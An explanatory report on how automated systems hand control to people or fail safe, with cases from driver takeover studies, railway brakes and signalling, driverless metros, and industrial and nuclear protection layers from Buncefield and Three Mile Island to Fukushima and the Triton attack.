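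Pilots also handle emergencies less well when surprised, even emergencies they have rehearsed. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots familiar emergencies, such as a stall or an engine failure. The pilots responded well and similarly when the emergency came as it does in training. When it came unexpectedly, they did worse and their responses varied far more. Casner and colleagues later found that pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better with the three failed instruments than those who did not, and suspect that the training covers only a few familiar faults. Varied and unpredictable training scenarios seem to prepare pilots better for the unexpected.

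### What helps

Zhang and colleagues measured how many seconds faster or slower several factors make drivers when they take over. Each figure is an average difference between two conditions within the same experiments.

| Condition | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
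| A takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| A request that the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s faster |
| A hands-free visual task, compared with no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
| A device in the driver's hands | 1.33 s slower |

The results for sound and vibration, for anticipation and for closed eyes each rest on five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is better established and has a simple explanation, which is that drivers have to move their arms back to a driving position. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that this movement took longer than perceiving and processing the signal. They suggest banning handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible and showing films or text on a fixed display instead.

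Practice helps a lot for the little effort it takes, but part of the benefit may come from meeting the same scenario twice. A driver who has already steered around a broken-down car in the simulator knows what to expect from the next alarm. That knowledge is less useful on a real road, where the next problem may be missing lane markings.

Displays have helped less than Norman's argument for better feedback might suggest. Takeover time barely changed when signals showed where the danger was, or when lights at the edge of the driver's vision showed the state of the automation or the surroundings. These displays might still help drivers choose a better response, which takeover time does not measure. Onnasch and colleagues did not find that clearer displays reduced the harm from automation failures, but they had too few experiments to rule this out.

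Warning drivers earlier is more promising, even though they then take over more slowly. Zhang and colleagues argue that designers should give drivers time to respond carefully rather than aim for the shortest possible takeover time. They suggest longer-range sensors, or cars that pass warnings to one another.

### What a simulator cannot show

Almost all of these results come from simulators, and only five of the 129 driving studies used a real car. Participants who know a crash cannot hurt them may feel less need to hurry, so a simulator could make people look slower than they would be in a real car.

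Most of the other distortions make people look better at taking over. Anyone who volunteers for a study of automated driving expects the automation to stop at some point. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society reports that Eriksson and Stanton's drivers received a request every 30 to 45 seconds. Merat and colleagues' participants had all been in two earlier experiments on automation. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, the same people went through several conditions, and the second takeover is about a second faster than the first.

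Mean takeover times also leave out failures. Some participants never responded to the request, so they have no time to include in the average. An experiment that gives drivers 7 seconds before a collision cannot record a successful takeover at 9 seconds.

An experiment of an hour or two also cannot reproduce the effect of using reliable automation for months. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people monitored automation much less closely within a single laboratory session. Someone who has commuted with the same system for a year has had far longer to stop checking it, and may be looking at a phone when they need to take over, as the safety driver was in the fatal Tempe crash of 2018.

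## How did railways learn to stop a train without its driver?

Long before psychologists measured how quickly people take over from automation, railway engineers were building trains that stop without anyone having to react. A stopped train is safe as long as signals keep other trains away, but engineers had to make sure trains stopped when the driver, the brakes or the signals failed. They developed these safeguards gradually, often after an accident.

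### Air that holds the brakes off

In 1869 the American inventor George Westinghouse patented a brake that sent compressed air from the locomotive along a pipe to press brake blocks against the wheels. If the pipe burst or the train came apart, the air escaped and the brakes failed.

Westinghouse's automatic brake of 1872 applies the brakes when the air pressure in the brake pipe falls, rather than when it rises. Each vehicle has a small reservoir filled from the pipe, and a valve that responds to the difference in pressure between the two. While the pipe is full, the valve lets air out of the brake cylinder. When the pressure in the pipe falls, the valve connects the reservoir to the cylinder, and the brakes go on. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe, and a burst hose has the same effect. Ordinary stops therefore use most of the equipment that an emergency stop needs.

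This protection has a time limit, because air slowly leaks from the cylinders and reservoirs. Crews have to secure a parked train with handbrakes.

Many British and Irish trains still had brakes without this property in 1889. On 12 June that year, an excursion train full of Sunday school children stalled on a steep climb near Armagh, in the north of Ireland. According to the official accident report, which Sinton Family Trees reproduces, the train had 15 vehicles and a "non-automatic vacuum brake", which worked only on vehicles connected to the engine. The crew decided to take the train over the summit in two parts and uncoupled the rear vehicles, leaving a handbrake to hold them. The rear vehicles ran back down the hill into the following train, and about 80 people died. Automatic brakes would have come on when the vehicles were uncoupled.

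Six days after the collision, a member of Parliament said in a question recorded in Hansard that government inspectors had recommended automatic brakes in reports on "many hundred accidents" since 1877. This was only a politician's claim, but it suggests that railway companies had long known of the danger. Parliament responded to the collision with the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*. The Act allowed the Board of Trade to order continuous automatic brakes, interlocking, which prevents staff from setting points and signals that conflict, and the block system, which normally allows only one train at a time into each section of line.

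### Current in the rails and a foot on the pedal

The block system depends on knowing whether a section is empty, which a track circuit detects electrically. A battery or other supply feeds a small current into the rails at one end of the section. At the other end, the current holds a switch in the position that allows the signal to show clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, so too little current reaches the switch to hold it there, and the signal changes to danger. A dead battery or a cut wire has the same effect. The circuit cannot distinguish these faults from a train, but in every case it keeps other trains out.

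The dead man's device applies the same idea to the driver, who must keep a pedal or a spring-loaded handle in position while the train is moving. If the driver collapses and lets go, the device cuts the power and applies the brakes.

The train needs air pressure, electric current and foot pressure to run, so losing any of them stops it. Software engineers can copy this arrangement with credentials that expire unless someone renews them.

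### Warnings that drivers cancelled by habit

The dead man's device does not stop a train whose driver is conscious but misses a signal. British Railways began installing the Automatic Warning System (AWS) in the 1950s to guard against this. Magnets between the rails, usually about 180 metres before a signal, trigger a sound in the cab. A bell means the signal is clear, and a horn means it shows caution or danger. If the driver does not press a button within a few seconds of the horn, the system applies the brakes. If the driver does press it, a black and yellow disc appears as a reminder, and the driver remains responsible for braking.

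AWS therefore stops the train if the driver is unconscious, but not if the driver presses the button without thinking. On a busy line with one caution signal after another, pressing the button can become automatic. People who repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions can fall into a similar habit.

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (2008) described such a case at Didcot, in southern England, in 2007. The driver probably expected a caution signal to clear before he reached it, lost concentration and did not register what it showed. He cancelled two AWS warnings in quick succession without checking the signal, then passed the next signal at danger.

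The horn also had more than one meaning. McLeod, Walker and Mills, in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, examined the risks of using it for warnings unrelated to signals. A temporary speed restriction, for example, can set off the same horn as a red signal. Each added use makes it easier for a driver to mistake what the horn is warning about.

Two fatal collisions in west London showed different weaknesses in this arrangement. At Southall in September 1997, a high-speed train passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Earlier that day, another driver had found an AWS fault that kept the brakes from releasing. He switched the system off so the train could run but did not report the fault as the rules required, so signalling staff took no extra precautions. The Irish Times' *Rail system and driver both blamed* reports that the official inquiry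 named the later driver's "unexplained inattention" as the primary cause, but ranked failures by the train company and by Railtrack, which owned the track, as equally potent.

The faulty AWS had failed safe, in the sense that it held the brakes on. But a train that won't move is a problem for the railway, and the quickest way to get it moving was to switch off the warning system. The train then ran for hours without it.

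At Ladbroke Grove in October 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal and collided with an oncoming express, killing 31 people. This time AWS was working, so the driver must have cancelled its warning, or the brakes would have gone on. He died in the collision and could not be asked why, but he may have forgotten that the previous signal had shown caution and attributed the warning horn to something other than the red signal.

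### Working out when to brake

A driver has to start braking long before a red signal, because trains need a great deal of room to stop:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A train travelling at 40 metres per second (144 km/h) covers 200 metres if 5 seconds pass before its brakes take hold. If it then slows by 0.8 metres per second every second, it needs another 40² ÷ (2 × 0.8) = 1,000 metres to stop, or 1,200 metres in all. At half the speed, it would need only 350 metres.

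Cancelling a caution warning is dangerous because the next horn may sound only 180 metres before the red signal. Even if this train's brakes acted immediately, it would pass the signal at about 36 metres per second (130 km/h).

Automatic train protection (ATP) makes the calculation for the driver and enforces the result. Equipment on the track sends the train the distance to the next stopping point and any speed limits on the way. A computer on board combines these with the train's braking ability and works out the highest speed from which it can still stop in time. For the train in the example, ignoring the delay before the brakes take hold, the limits are:

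| Distance to the stopping point | Highest speed from which the train can stop |
|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 144 km/h |
| 500 m | 102 km/h |
| 250 m | 72 km/h |
| 100 m | 46 km/h |

These speeds form a braking curve when plotted on a graph. Real systems set the curve lower to allow for brake delay, slopes and slippery rails. The computer warns the driver if the train's speed gets close to the curve and applies the brakes if it goes over. Unlike with AWS, the driver cannot keep going too fast by acknowledging the warning, because the computer responds to the train's speed.

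The train at Southall had ATP, but it was not in operation. For most of its network, Britain chose the cheaper Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which checks a train's speed at fixed points and applies the brakes if the train is going too fast or passes a red signal. It does not monitor speed between those points, and a very fast train may run well past the signal before stopping. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Rail inquiry* reports that the joint inquiry into the two collisions, led by Lord Cullen and Professor John Uff, highlighted weaknesses in TPWS but concluded that its installation should continue. Installing TPWS was a reasonable compromise if the alternative was to rely on AWS alone for years while waiting for full ATP.

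Equipment that can apply the brakes automatically protects a train only while it is switched on. In 2014 a passenger train passed two red signals at Greenford, in west London, because its driver did not react and its TPWS equipment had isolated itself when he prepared the train for departure. A flashing light in the cab showed that the equipment was isolated. A year later, the crew of a steam locomotive switched off AWS to get around an automatic brake application, which also disabled TPWS, and their train passed a red signal.

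### Wrong-side failures

Railway engineers call a fault a "wrong-side failure" when it leaves a system less restrictive than it should be. Fail-safe design aims to prevent such faults, but it can only deal with the kinds of failure its designers considered.

On 31 January 2003, a commuter train left the track on a curve near Waterfall, south of Sydney, killing the driver and six other people. According to the summary of the official inquiry on Research Data Australia, the driver had suffered a cardiac arrest. The weight of his legs kept the dead man's pedal in its set position after he collapsed, so the brakes never went on. Rail Express reports that the train continued to accelerate and that the guard, the railway's other safeguard, did not intervene.

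Staff had reported concerns about the pedal's weakness as early as 1988, soon after this type of train entered service, according to Rail Express. The World Socialist Web Site (2004), a partisan outlet, adds that at least three reports between 1992 and 1996 warned about the weight of an unconscious driver's leg. They recommended vigilance control, which makes drivers press a button from time to time to show that they are alert. The railway did not follow this advice.

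An unconscious driver cannot press a button, so vigilance control would probably have stopped the train. It is less useful against inattention, since drivers can learn to press the button by habit, as they did with AWS.

On 22 June 2009, six years after Waterfall, a track circuit in Washington, D.C., failed to detect a metro train that had stopped near Fort Totten station. Another train ran into the back of it, and nine people died. *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the report by the US accident investigation agency, NTSB, found that electronic modules in the track circuit had produced a stray signal. It resembled the normal signal, so the receiver registered the track as clear.

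In a letter about the accident, the NTSB explained that the automatic control system should have sent both trains speed commands that kept them safely apart. Because the system did not detect the train in front, it stopped sending it commands and the train came to a halt, which was the fail-safe response for that train on its own. But the system still allowed the train behind to run at line speed, and by the time its operator could see the stopped train, it was too late to brake.

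BTW Media points out that without a valid signal, the track should have counted as occupied. The designers had protected the circuit against losing its signal but not against a fault that imitated one. The pedal at Waterfall had a similar weakness, because it responded to pressure whether or not the driver was conscious.

Maintenance staff could have found the fault. The same metro had two near-collisions in 2005 after another track circuit failed to detect trains, and its engineers then developed a better test. RT&S's *NTSB cites track circuit failure and WMATA's lack of safety culture* reports that this test would have identified the faulty circuit before the accident, but the metro did not use it across the network. A fail-safe device can therefore need regular testing for faults that do not stop trains, since service may run normally until the device's protection is needed.

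### Trains with nobody at the controls

Metro systems can take the driver out altogether because they control most of what happens on their tracks. The industry sorts them into grades of automation (GoA), which RATP Group, the operator of the Paris metro, describes in much the same way as other companies:

| Grade | Who runs the train | Who handles the unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | A driver, with automatic protection | The driver |
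| GoA2 | Automation between stations; a driver works the doors and authorises departure | The driver |
| GoA3 | Automation; an attendant works the doors | The attendant |
| GoA4 | Automation, including the doors | Staff in a remote control centre |

A GoA2 driver has to watch the track while the train drives itself, and people are bad at this kind of monitoring. At GoA4 nobody on board has to take over, but if the train stops between stations, there are no staff on board to help the passengers.

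*Étude sur les évacuations des métros automatiques* (2025), by STRMTG, the French safety agency for metros and trams, notes that automatic control systems frequently go into a safe fallback mode that stops trains in tunnels. A passenger may pull the evacuation handle and open the doors if the stop lasts, the heat rises or someone feels ill. Staff then have to cut the electricity so that nobody on the track is electrocuted. The loss of power stops other trains, whose passengers may also want to get out. Some evacuations in Paris have affected several thousand people at once.

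Stopped trains are safe from collisions, but passengers can still be harmed if they stay too long or leave at the wrong moment. Operators therefore try to bring a train to the next station before anyone gets out, even when there is a fire on board.

Control-room staff have to find out remotely what is happening. Kircher and Vaucher De La Croix (2025), two specialists at the train-control supplier Siemens, list reasons for pulling the handle, from fire, illness or a threat on board to a missed station or an animal left on the platform. Staff can look through cameras and speak to passengers, then decide whether to evacuate at once, wait for a station or do nothing. In a large incident, they may also face many alarms at once and know only roughly how many people are on the trains.

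*Journées d'échanges tramways et métro 2025* (Le Roy and Fasquel, 2025) reports two Siemens specialists' account of a system on a driverless line at Frankfurt airport. If a passenger pulls the emergency handle while the train is standing between stations, the doors stay locked for up to 240 seconds. Meanwhile, the operator can talk to the passengers and either reset the handle or start an evacuation. Because the operator's radio command might not reach the train, an onboard timer unlocks the doors after 240 seconds even if no command arrives. The operator can shorten the delay, for instance when the system detects a fire.

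This gives a person time to decide without making the passengers' escape depend on the decision. But it does not suit every line. An engineer from the Paris metro objected that Frankfurt's line runs above ground, while a fire in a tunnel with several trains to evacuate leaves less time. Planners at Marseille prefer to unlock the doors at once but cut the power only when someone opens one. Vaucher De La Croix replied that passengers could then be on the walkway near a 750-volt supply before the power goes off.

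French figures suggest that evacuations happen regularly. *Rapport annuel 2024* (Fasquel, 2025) records 161 organised and 22 spontaneous evacuations between stations in 2024, on metros and the parts of the Paris regional express network that STRMTG oversees. STRMTG's evacuation study gives an average of only 40 a year over the past decade. One incident can lead to several evacuations, which may explain part of the difference.

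### The safety record

*Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from the international public transport association UITP, counted 2,279 km of GoA4 line in 60 cities at the end of 2023. This was 11% of the world's metro length and 75% more than in 2020. A RATP Group subsidiary that runs such lines says their length could double by 2030, according to Railway Pro's *Study*.

In France, 14 of 31 metro lines were driverless at the end of 2024, and they accounted for 53% of the distance metro trains travelled that year. Across all the lines Fasquel covers, with and without drivers, passengers made about 2.6 billion trips in 2024. Trains derailed three times but never collided with one another, and four people died in accidents, not counting suicides. This is a very good record, but it does not show that removing the driver made the lines safer. Fasquel warns that the lines' trains, platforms and equipment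 differ too much for comparisons between networks to be meaningful.

Platform screen doors, which separate the platform from the track, make such a comparison especially difficult. In 2024, France recorded 79 deliberate track intrusions on lines with these doors and 4,280 on lines without them. Driverless lines usually have the doors, so some of their safety comes from keeping people off the track.

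The doors can also trap people. In January 2022 a passenger died on Shanghai's driverless Line 15 after a platform door trapped her and a train struck her. OECD's *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* (2022) attributes her death to a malfunction or an operating error, but an AI system wrote the summary, so it is not reliable evidence of the cause.

Before Paris automated its Line 4, drivers watched passengers getting on and off. According to Le Roy and Fasquel, cameras now check the wider gaps between the train and the platform doors for people, and the train cannot leave until the system confirms that the gap is empty. If two cameras fail, the system treats the gap as occupied and the train stays in the station. The Paris metro's representative said that nobody had fallen into a gap or become trapped between the two sets of doors since the platform doors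 were installed.

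## How do industrial plants divide an emergency between machines and operators?

A refinery that shuts down may need days to restart, whereas a metro train held in a station because two cameras have failed delays its passengers by a few minutes. Starting up and shutting down are also among the more dangerous things a plant does. Engineers still design refineries, chemical works and power stations to trip, or shut down automatically, when a measured value crosses a limit, but they usually put two milder responses ahead of the trip, one of which depends on a person.

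### Four layers

When the pressure in a vessel can rise too far, the ordinary control system measures it and adjusts a valve to keep it steady. If the pressure rises anyway, an alarm sounds, and an operator looks for the cause and perhaps cuts the feed. If the pressure keeps rising, a separate safety system with its own sensors, computer and valves shuts down the plant. If that system fails too, the pressure itself forces open a relief valve. Physical protection also includes bunds, which are walls built around storage tanks to hold spilled liquid.

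Most safety systems fail safe much as a train's automatic brake does. Compressed air holds each shut-off valve open against a spring, which closes the valve if the air pressure is lost. Designers also often fit three sensors and have the plant shut down when any two indicate danger, so a single broken sensor can't stop a healthy plant or keep a dangerous one running.

Operators get a chance to respond before the automatic trip because they may be able to solve the problem without stopping production. The Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, argues that human response can be a great safeguard because people can recognise a false alarm and prevent an unnecessary shutdown. This order also fits Bainbridge's rule that operators can handle responses that can safely wait several minutes.

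### Putting numbers on the layers

Engineers use a method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often a hazard will get past all the layers. They multiply the frequency of the hazard by the probability that each layer fails when needed. Suppose that something goes wrong 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to deal with it 1 time in 10, and the trip fails 1 time in 100:

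0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

That is one accident in 10,000 years. *Basic Introduction to SIL Assessment using Layers of Protection Analysis LOPA*, a set of training slides (2023), gives a similar example in which a distillation column loses its cooling water four times a year. The column's design fails 4 times in 1,000, the operator fails 15 times in 100, the relief valve fails 1 time in 10, and the escaping vapour ignites 3 times in 10. Multiplying these figures gives about one fire in 14,000 years. The column's design provides most of the protection, while the operator reduces the risk less than sevenfold.

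The international standards for safety systems sort trips into safety integrity levels (SILs), which are ranges of failure probability. For systems that rarely have to act, the ranges are:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
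| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A system's place in the table depends on how often staff test it. For a single part with hidden faults, such as a shut-off valve that can stick open, the average probability of failure is roughly:

failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

If a valve sticks once in 50 years on average and staff test it every year, the probability that it is stuck when needed is about 0.01 (0.02 × 1 ÷ 2). If they test it every five years, the probability is about 0.05.

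### Why operators earn only a factor of ten

Standard practice gives an operator's response to an alarm one "credit", which assumes a failure probability of 0.1, the same as the weakest trip in the table. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking whether a particular response is reliable enough for that credit. The tool compares the time available with the time an operator needs to decide and act, and adjusts for the operator's working conditions.

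The figure has to cover the equipment as well as the operator, because the instrument must work, the alarm must sound, and the valve must move when the operator turns it. The alarm also usually runs through the ordinary control system, and the process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, lets designers claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk from equipment not built to safety-system rules.

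The factor of ten is a convention, and a given control room may not achieve it. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies do enough to ensure that the response succeeds 90% of the time. The Process Improvement Institute (2011) reports that some companies give operators no credit at all, partly because error rates are hard to estimate and measure. The consultancy counters in its later paper that instruments also fail.

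Companies have a financial reason to claim the credit. In the first example, a company that wants no more than one accident in 10,000 years needs a trip that fails 1 time in 100. If it could not count on the operator, it would need a trip that fails only 1 time in 1,000, which costs more to build and test. A company that overestimates its operator will therefore build a weaker safety system.

### When two layers share a sensor

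Multiplying the probabilities is only valid if the layers fail independently. Suppose the operator's alarm and the trip both take their reading from one sensor, which fails 2 times in 100. If the sensor fails, neither can respond. If it works, the original probabilities apply:

0.1 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0021 accidents a year

This is about one accident in 480 years, roughly twenty times the rate first estimated. Making the trip ten times more reliable barely changes the result, because nearly all the risk now comes from the shared sensor. Giving each layer its own sensor of the same quality cuts the rate to about 0.00035 accidents a year, a sixth of the rate with a shared sensor. Even separate sensors can fail together if the same technician sets both wrongly or the same flood reaches both.

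At Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, north of London, Tank 912 had three alarms at successively higher levels that shared one gauge in this way. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling the tank with petrol. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the regulators of Britain's major-hazard sites, recounts that the gauge stuck at 3:05 the next morning. The supervisors relied on the alarms, but the display had frozen below the alarm levels while the tank kept filling.

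Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37. More than 250,000 litres escaped, forming a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. The cloud exploded just after 6 o'clock, injuring over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. The gauge had stuck two and a half hours before the tank overflowed, which left easily enough time for a person to act, but no signal alerted anyone.

The depot also had an independent switch above the alarm levels, which should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm. Its test lever had to be padlocked in the working position. The contractors who installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was there to stop tampering, and left it off. After each periodic test, which was supposed to uncover hidden faults, they left the lever either in the position that disabled the switch or free to fall into it.

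Other protection did not work as designed. The supervisors' screen had a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected. In an emergency, they had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on a neighbouring site to stop the pipeline filling Tank 912. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and did not always log the fault. A LOPA based on the drawings would have counted layers that the depot did not have.

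A later version of the gauge's software could have detected the fault by comparing the tank's level reading with its filling data. A reading that stays constant while fuel flows in must be wrong, even if it is well below every alarm level.

### Three Mile Island

Unlike the operators at Buncefield, who received no alarm, those at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania had many alarms on 28 March 1979 but misunderstood what was happening.

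A pump that supplied cooling water stopped, the pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened. Marsh (2023) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* that the reactor shut down automatically eight seconds later. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the reactor still needed water.

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve that should have closed when the pressure fell stuck open. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, published that October, found that the control room light showed only that the valve had received its signal to close, not whether it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours and the fuel began to overheat, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons from the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*.

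Emergency pumps had started, but closed valves kept the water from reaching the steam generators. Two other indicator lights correctly showed that the valves were closed, but the operators took eight minutes to find and open the valves. Physics Today quotes the commission's explanation that a maintenance tag covered one light and that nobody knows why the operator missed the other.

Emergency cooling started automatically, but within about five minutes the operators made their most damaging decision and cut it back. A gauge correctly showed a high water level in one tank, and they had been trained not to overfill the system. But the level was high because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into that tank, so it no longer showed how much water covered the fuel.

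More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor testified that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit, even in normal operation. A supervisor arriving for the next shift eventually had a backup valve closed, which stopped the leak. About half the fuel had already melted or would later melt, but the containment kept most of the radioactive material inside.

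Some investigators called the fundamental cause "operator error". The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but thought the label did not explain why they turned it down. It pointed to their poor training and the causes of their confusion. Its reasoning is sound, since another crew with the same training, lights and gauges might well have done the same.

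### Alarm floods

An alarm flood occurs when more alarms arrive than an operator can read and act on. One fault can cause a flood by pushing many measurements past their limits at once. A stopped pump, for example, may set off alarms for low flow, low pressure, rising temperature and falling level downstream. Alarms also became much cheaper to add when computers replaced wired panels. Engineers once had to find room for a lamp and pay for its wiring, but now they could add an alarm by typing in a limit.

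The standard example is the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disturbed several of its units, and the operators spent about five hours trying to bring them back under control. Liquid built up in a vessel because its outlet valve was closed, though the control system showed it as open. The liquid eventually overflowed into the flare system, a pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people were injured, none seriously.

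The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's safety regulator, counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, or one every 2.4 seconds for the two operators on duty. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators less effective. Their screens also lacked an overview of the process, which might have shown them that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. The operators tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

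In 1999, EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, published guidance on how many alarms an operator can handle. It considers one alarm every ten minutes very likely to be acceptable in steady operation, and more than one a minute very likely to be unacceptable. After a major upset, an operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes, but more than 100 is definitely excessive. The operators at Milford Haven received more than 200 in ten minutes.

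The American standard ISA-18.2, first published in 2009, uses similar limits. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes and recommends that a plant spend less than 1% of its time in that state. It counts a signal as an alarm only if it requires a timely response from the operator, so a message that a pump has started as planned should go in a log.

Many plants have missed these targets by a wide margin. A widely reprinted comparison by Matrikon, a company that sold alarm management software, gave averages of six to nine alarms every ten minutes in the oil and gas, petrochemical and power industries, with peaks of 180 to 350. These figures are poor evidence of how plants perform today, because they are more than fifteen years old and Matrikon stood to profit from finding a problem. But even if the figures were greatly exaggerated, the plants would still have missed the targets.

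Plants can reduce the number of alarms by deleting those that need no action and suppressing those that a known event will always trigger, such as the low-flow alarm on a pump that someone has switched off. They can also reserve the highest priority for about 5% of alarms. Developers of software agents will face a similar problem if they send people too many permission prompts.

Alarm floods also undermine the calculation that credits operators with reducing risk by a factor of ten. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* lists dependability among the requirements for a protection layer and considers how floods and nuisance alarms affect it. An operator who handles nine out of ten single alarms on a quiet day may do far worse during an upset, when the most dangerous alarms tend to arrive. The hazard then makes the operator more likely to fail, so multiplying the probability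 of the hazard by the operator's quiet-day failure rate underestimates the risk.

### Thirty minutes without an operator

Designers of nuclear power stations try to keep people out of the most hurried part of an emergency. A rule in Germany and several other countries requires automatic systems to control any accident the plant is designed for, without help from operators, for the first 30 minutes. American practice has accepted shorter times for some simple operator actions. The rule makes the time condition a design requirement by giving the crew half an hour to find out what has happened before anything depends on them.

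The half-hour rule does not stop operators from acting sooner. Operators who misunderstand the situation can switch off the systems meant to protect the plant during that time, as the crew at Three Mile Island did within five minutes. The rule therefore works only with training and displays that help operators recognise when to leave the automatic systems alone.

Passive cooling relies on gravity, evaporation and the natural circulation of water instead of pumps. The makers of the AP1000, an American reactor design, say it can keep its fuel cool for 72 hours after an accident without operators or any AC power. An older device, the isolation condenser, passes steam from the reactor through tubes in a tank of water. The steam condenses and flows back down to the reactor. According to the American Nuclear Society, the condenser starts when valves on the return pipe open, and its tank holds enough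 water for about eight hours of cooling.

This cooling system works without pumps, but only if its valves are open. At Fukushima, a safety feature closed them.

### When the safe state is the wrong one

Unit 1 of the Fukushima Dai-ichi power station in Japan had two isolation condensers. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off its outside power and the reactor tripped. According to *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, part of the Japanese government's inquiry, both condensers started automatically at 14:52. They cooled the reactor so quickly that the operators stopped them after 11 minutes to keep the cooling rate within the permitted 55°C an hour. The operators then ran one condenser intermittently by opening and closing a single valve, as their procedures told them to.

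The condensers' pipes carried steam from the reactor out of its containment, so a broken pipe could have released radioactive material. A detection circuit closed all the open valves if it detected a break. It also closed them if it lost power, because it could not detect a break without power.

The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes after the earthquake and flooded the electrical equipment. The detection circuit lost power, so the valves began to close, as designed. Closing them is the safe response to a broken pipe, but no pipe had broken, and the reactor had almost no other way to lose heat. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the design "fail-dangerous" in this situation.

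Nobody realised what had happened. The lamps that showed the valves' positions had gone out, and the operators could not remember whether they had last opened or closed the valve they were using. None of them had run the condenser before that day. At 17:15, engineers in the site's emergency centre calculated that the falling water level would expose the fuel in about an hour. A working condenser should have prevented this, but neither they nor staff at the company's headquarters concluded that the condenser was not working.

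At 18:18, some of the lamps came back on and showed that two valves were closed. The operators always left one of them open, so they guessed that the automatic closure had worked, and they opened both. They then went outside to look for steam from the condenser's vents. They could not see the vents from the door, only a little steam above the building, which soon stopped. They feared that the condenser's tank was running dry and closed one of the valves again at 18:25. The emergency centre did not understand that they had closed it, so its staff went on believing that Unit 1 had cooling and worried more about Unit 2.

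Exactly how far each valve closed is uncertain. The valves took 20 to 30 seconds to close, and those inside the containment may have lost their own power partway. TEPCO, the station's owner, also found that they had not closed completely. But the tank of the condenser in use was still 65% full months later, so the condenser could not have removed much heat after the tsunami. The Science Council of Japan (2017) also estimates that the valves were almost completely closed and that the condenser stopped working.

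Valves that stayed in position when they lost power might not have saved the reactor either. Pressure records suggest that the operators had closed their valve just before the tsunami. If the other valves had stayed open, reopening that one at 18:18 could have restored the cooling. But the inquiry considers it highly possible that the fuel was already uncovered by then, because a crew had found high radiation at the reactor building half an hour earlier.

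The designers had the valves close because that was the safe position if a pipe broke. But closing them worsened a second danger, which a loss of all power was likely to cause. No single position was safe in both cases, so choosing the right one required either a circuit that could distinguish a broken pipe from a dead battery or operators who knew what the valves would do by themselves.

### A safety system under attack

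The faults at Buncefield and Fukushima were accidental, but in 2017 attackers targeted the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They gained access to the computer that engineers used to program the plant's safety controllers and installed malicious software, later named Triton, that could rewrite the controllers' instructions.

Each controller had three processors that ran the same program and compared their results. In August, the attackers' changes made this comparison fail on some of the controllers. Those controllers went to their safe state and tripped the plant. Staff had restarted the plant after an earlier trip in June without discovering the intrusion, but this time investigators found the malicious software.

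FireEye, the security company that published the first account of the attack, thought the shutdown was unintended and the attackers were working towards physical damage. With control of the safety system, they could have disabled the trip while the plant kept running normally, then used the ordinary control system to create a danger. Both layers would have failed together, as with the shared sensor, but deliberately and at a time the attackers chose.

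The comparison between processors was meant to detect equipment faults, and luckily a mistake by the attackers triggered it. A competent change to all three processors could have gone unnoticed until the plant needed to trip. The controllers also had a physical key switch to block program changes during normal running, but someone had left it in the position that allowed them.

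## What happened when aircraft automation gave control back, or took it?

The petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia was safe for the time being once its controllers had shut it down, but an aircraft can't safely stop in flight. Its wings hold it up only while air flows over them fast enough, and a cruising airliner may be half an hour from a runway, or hours away over an ocean.

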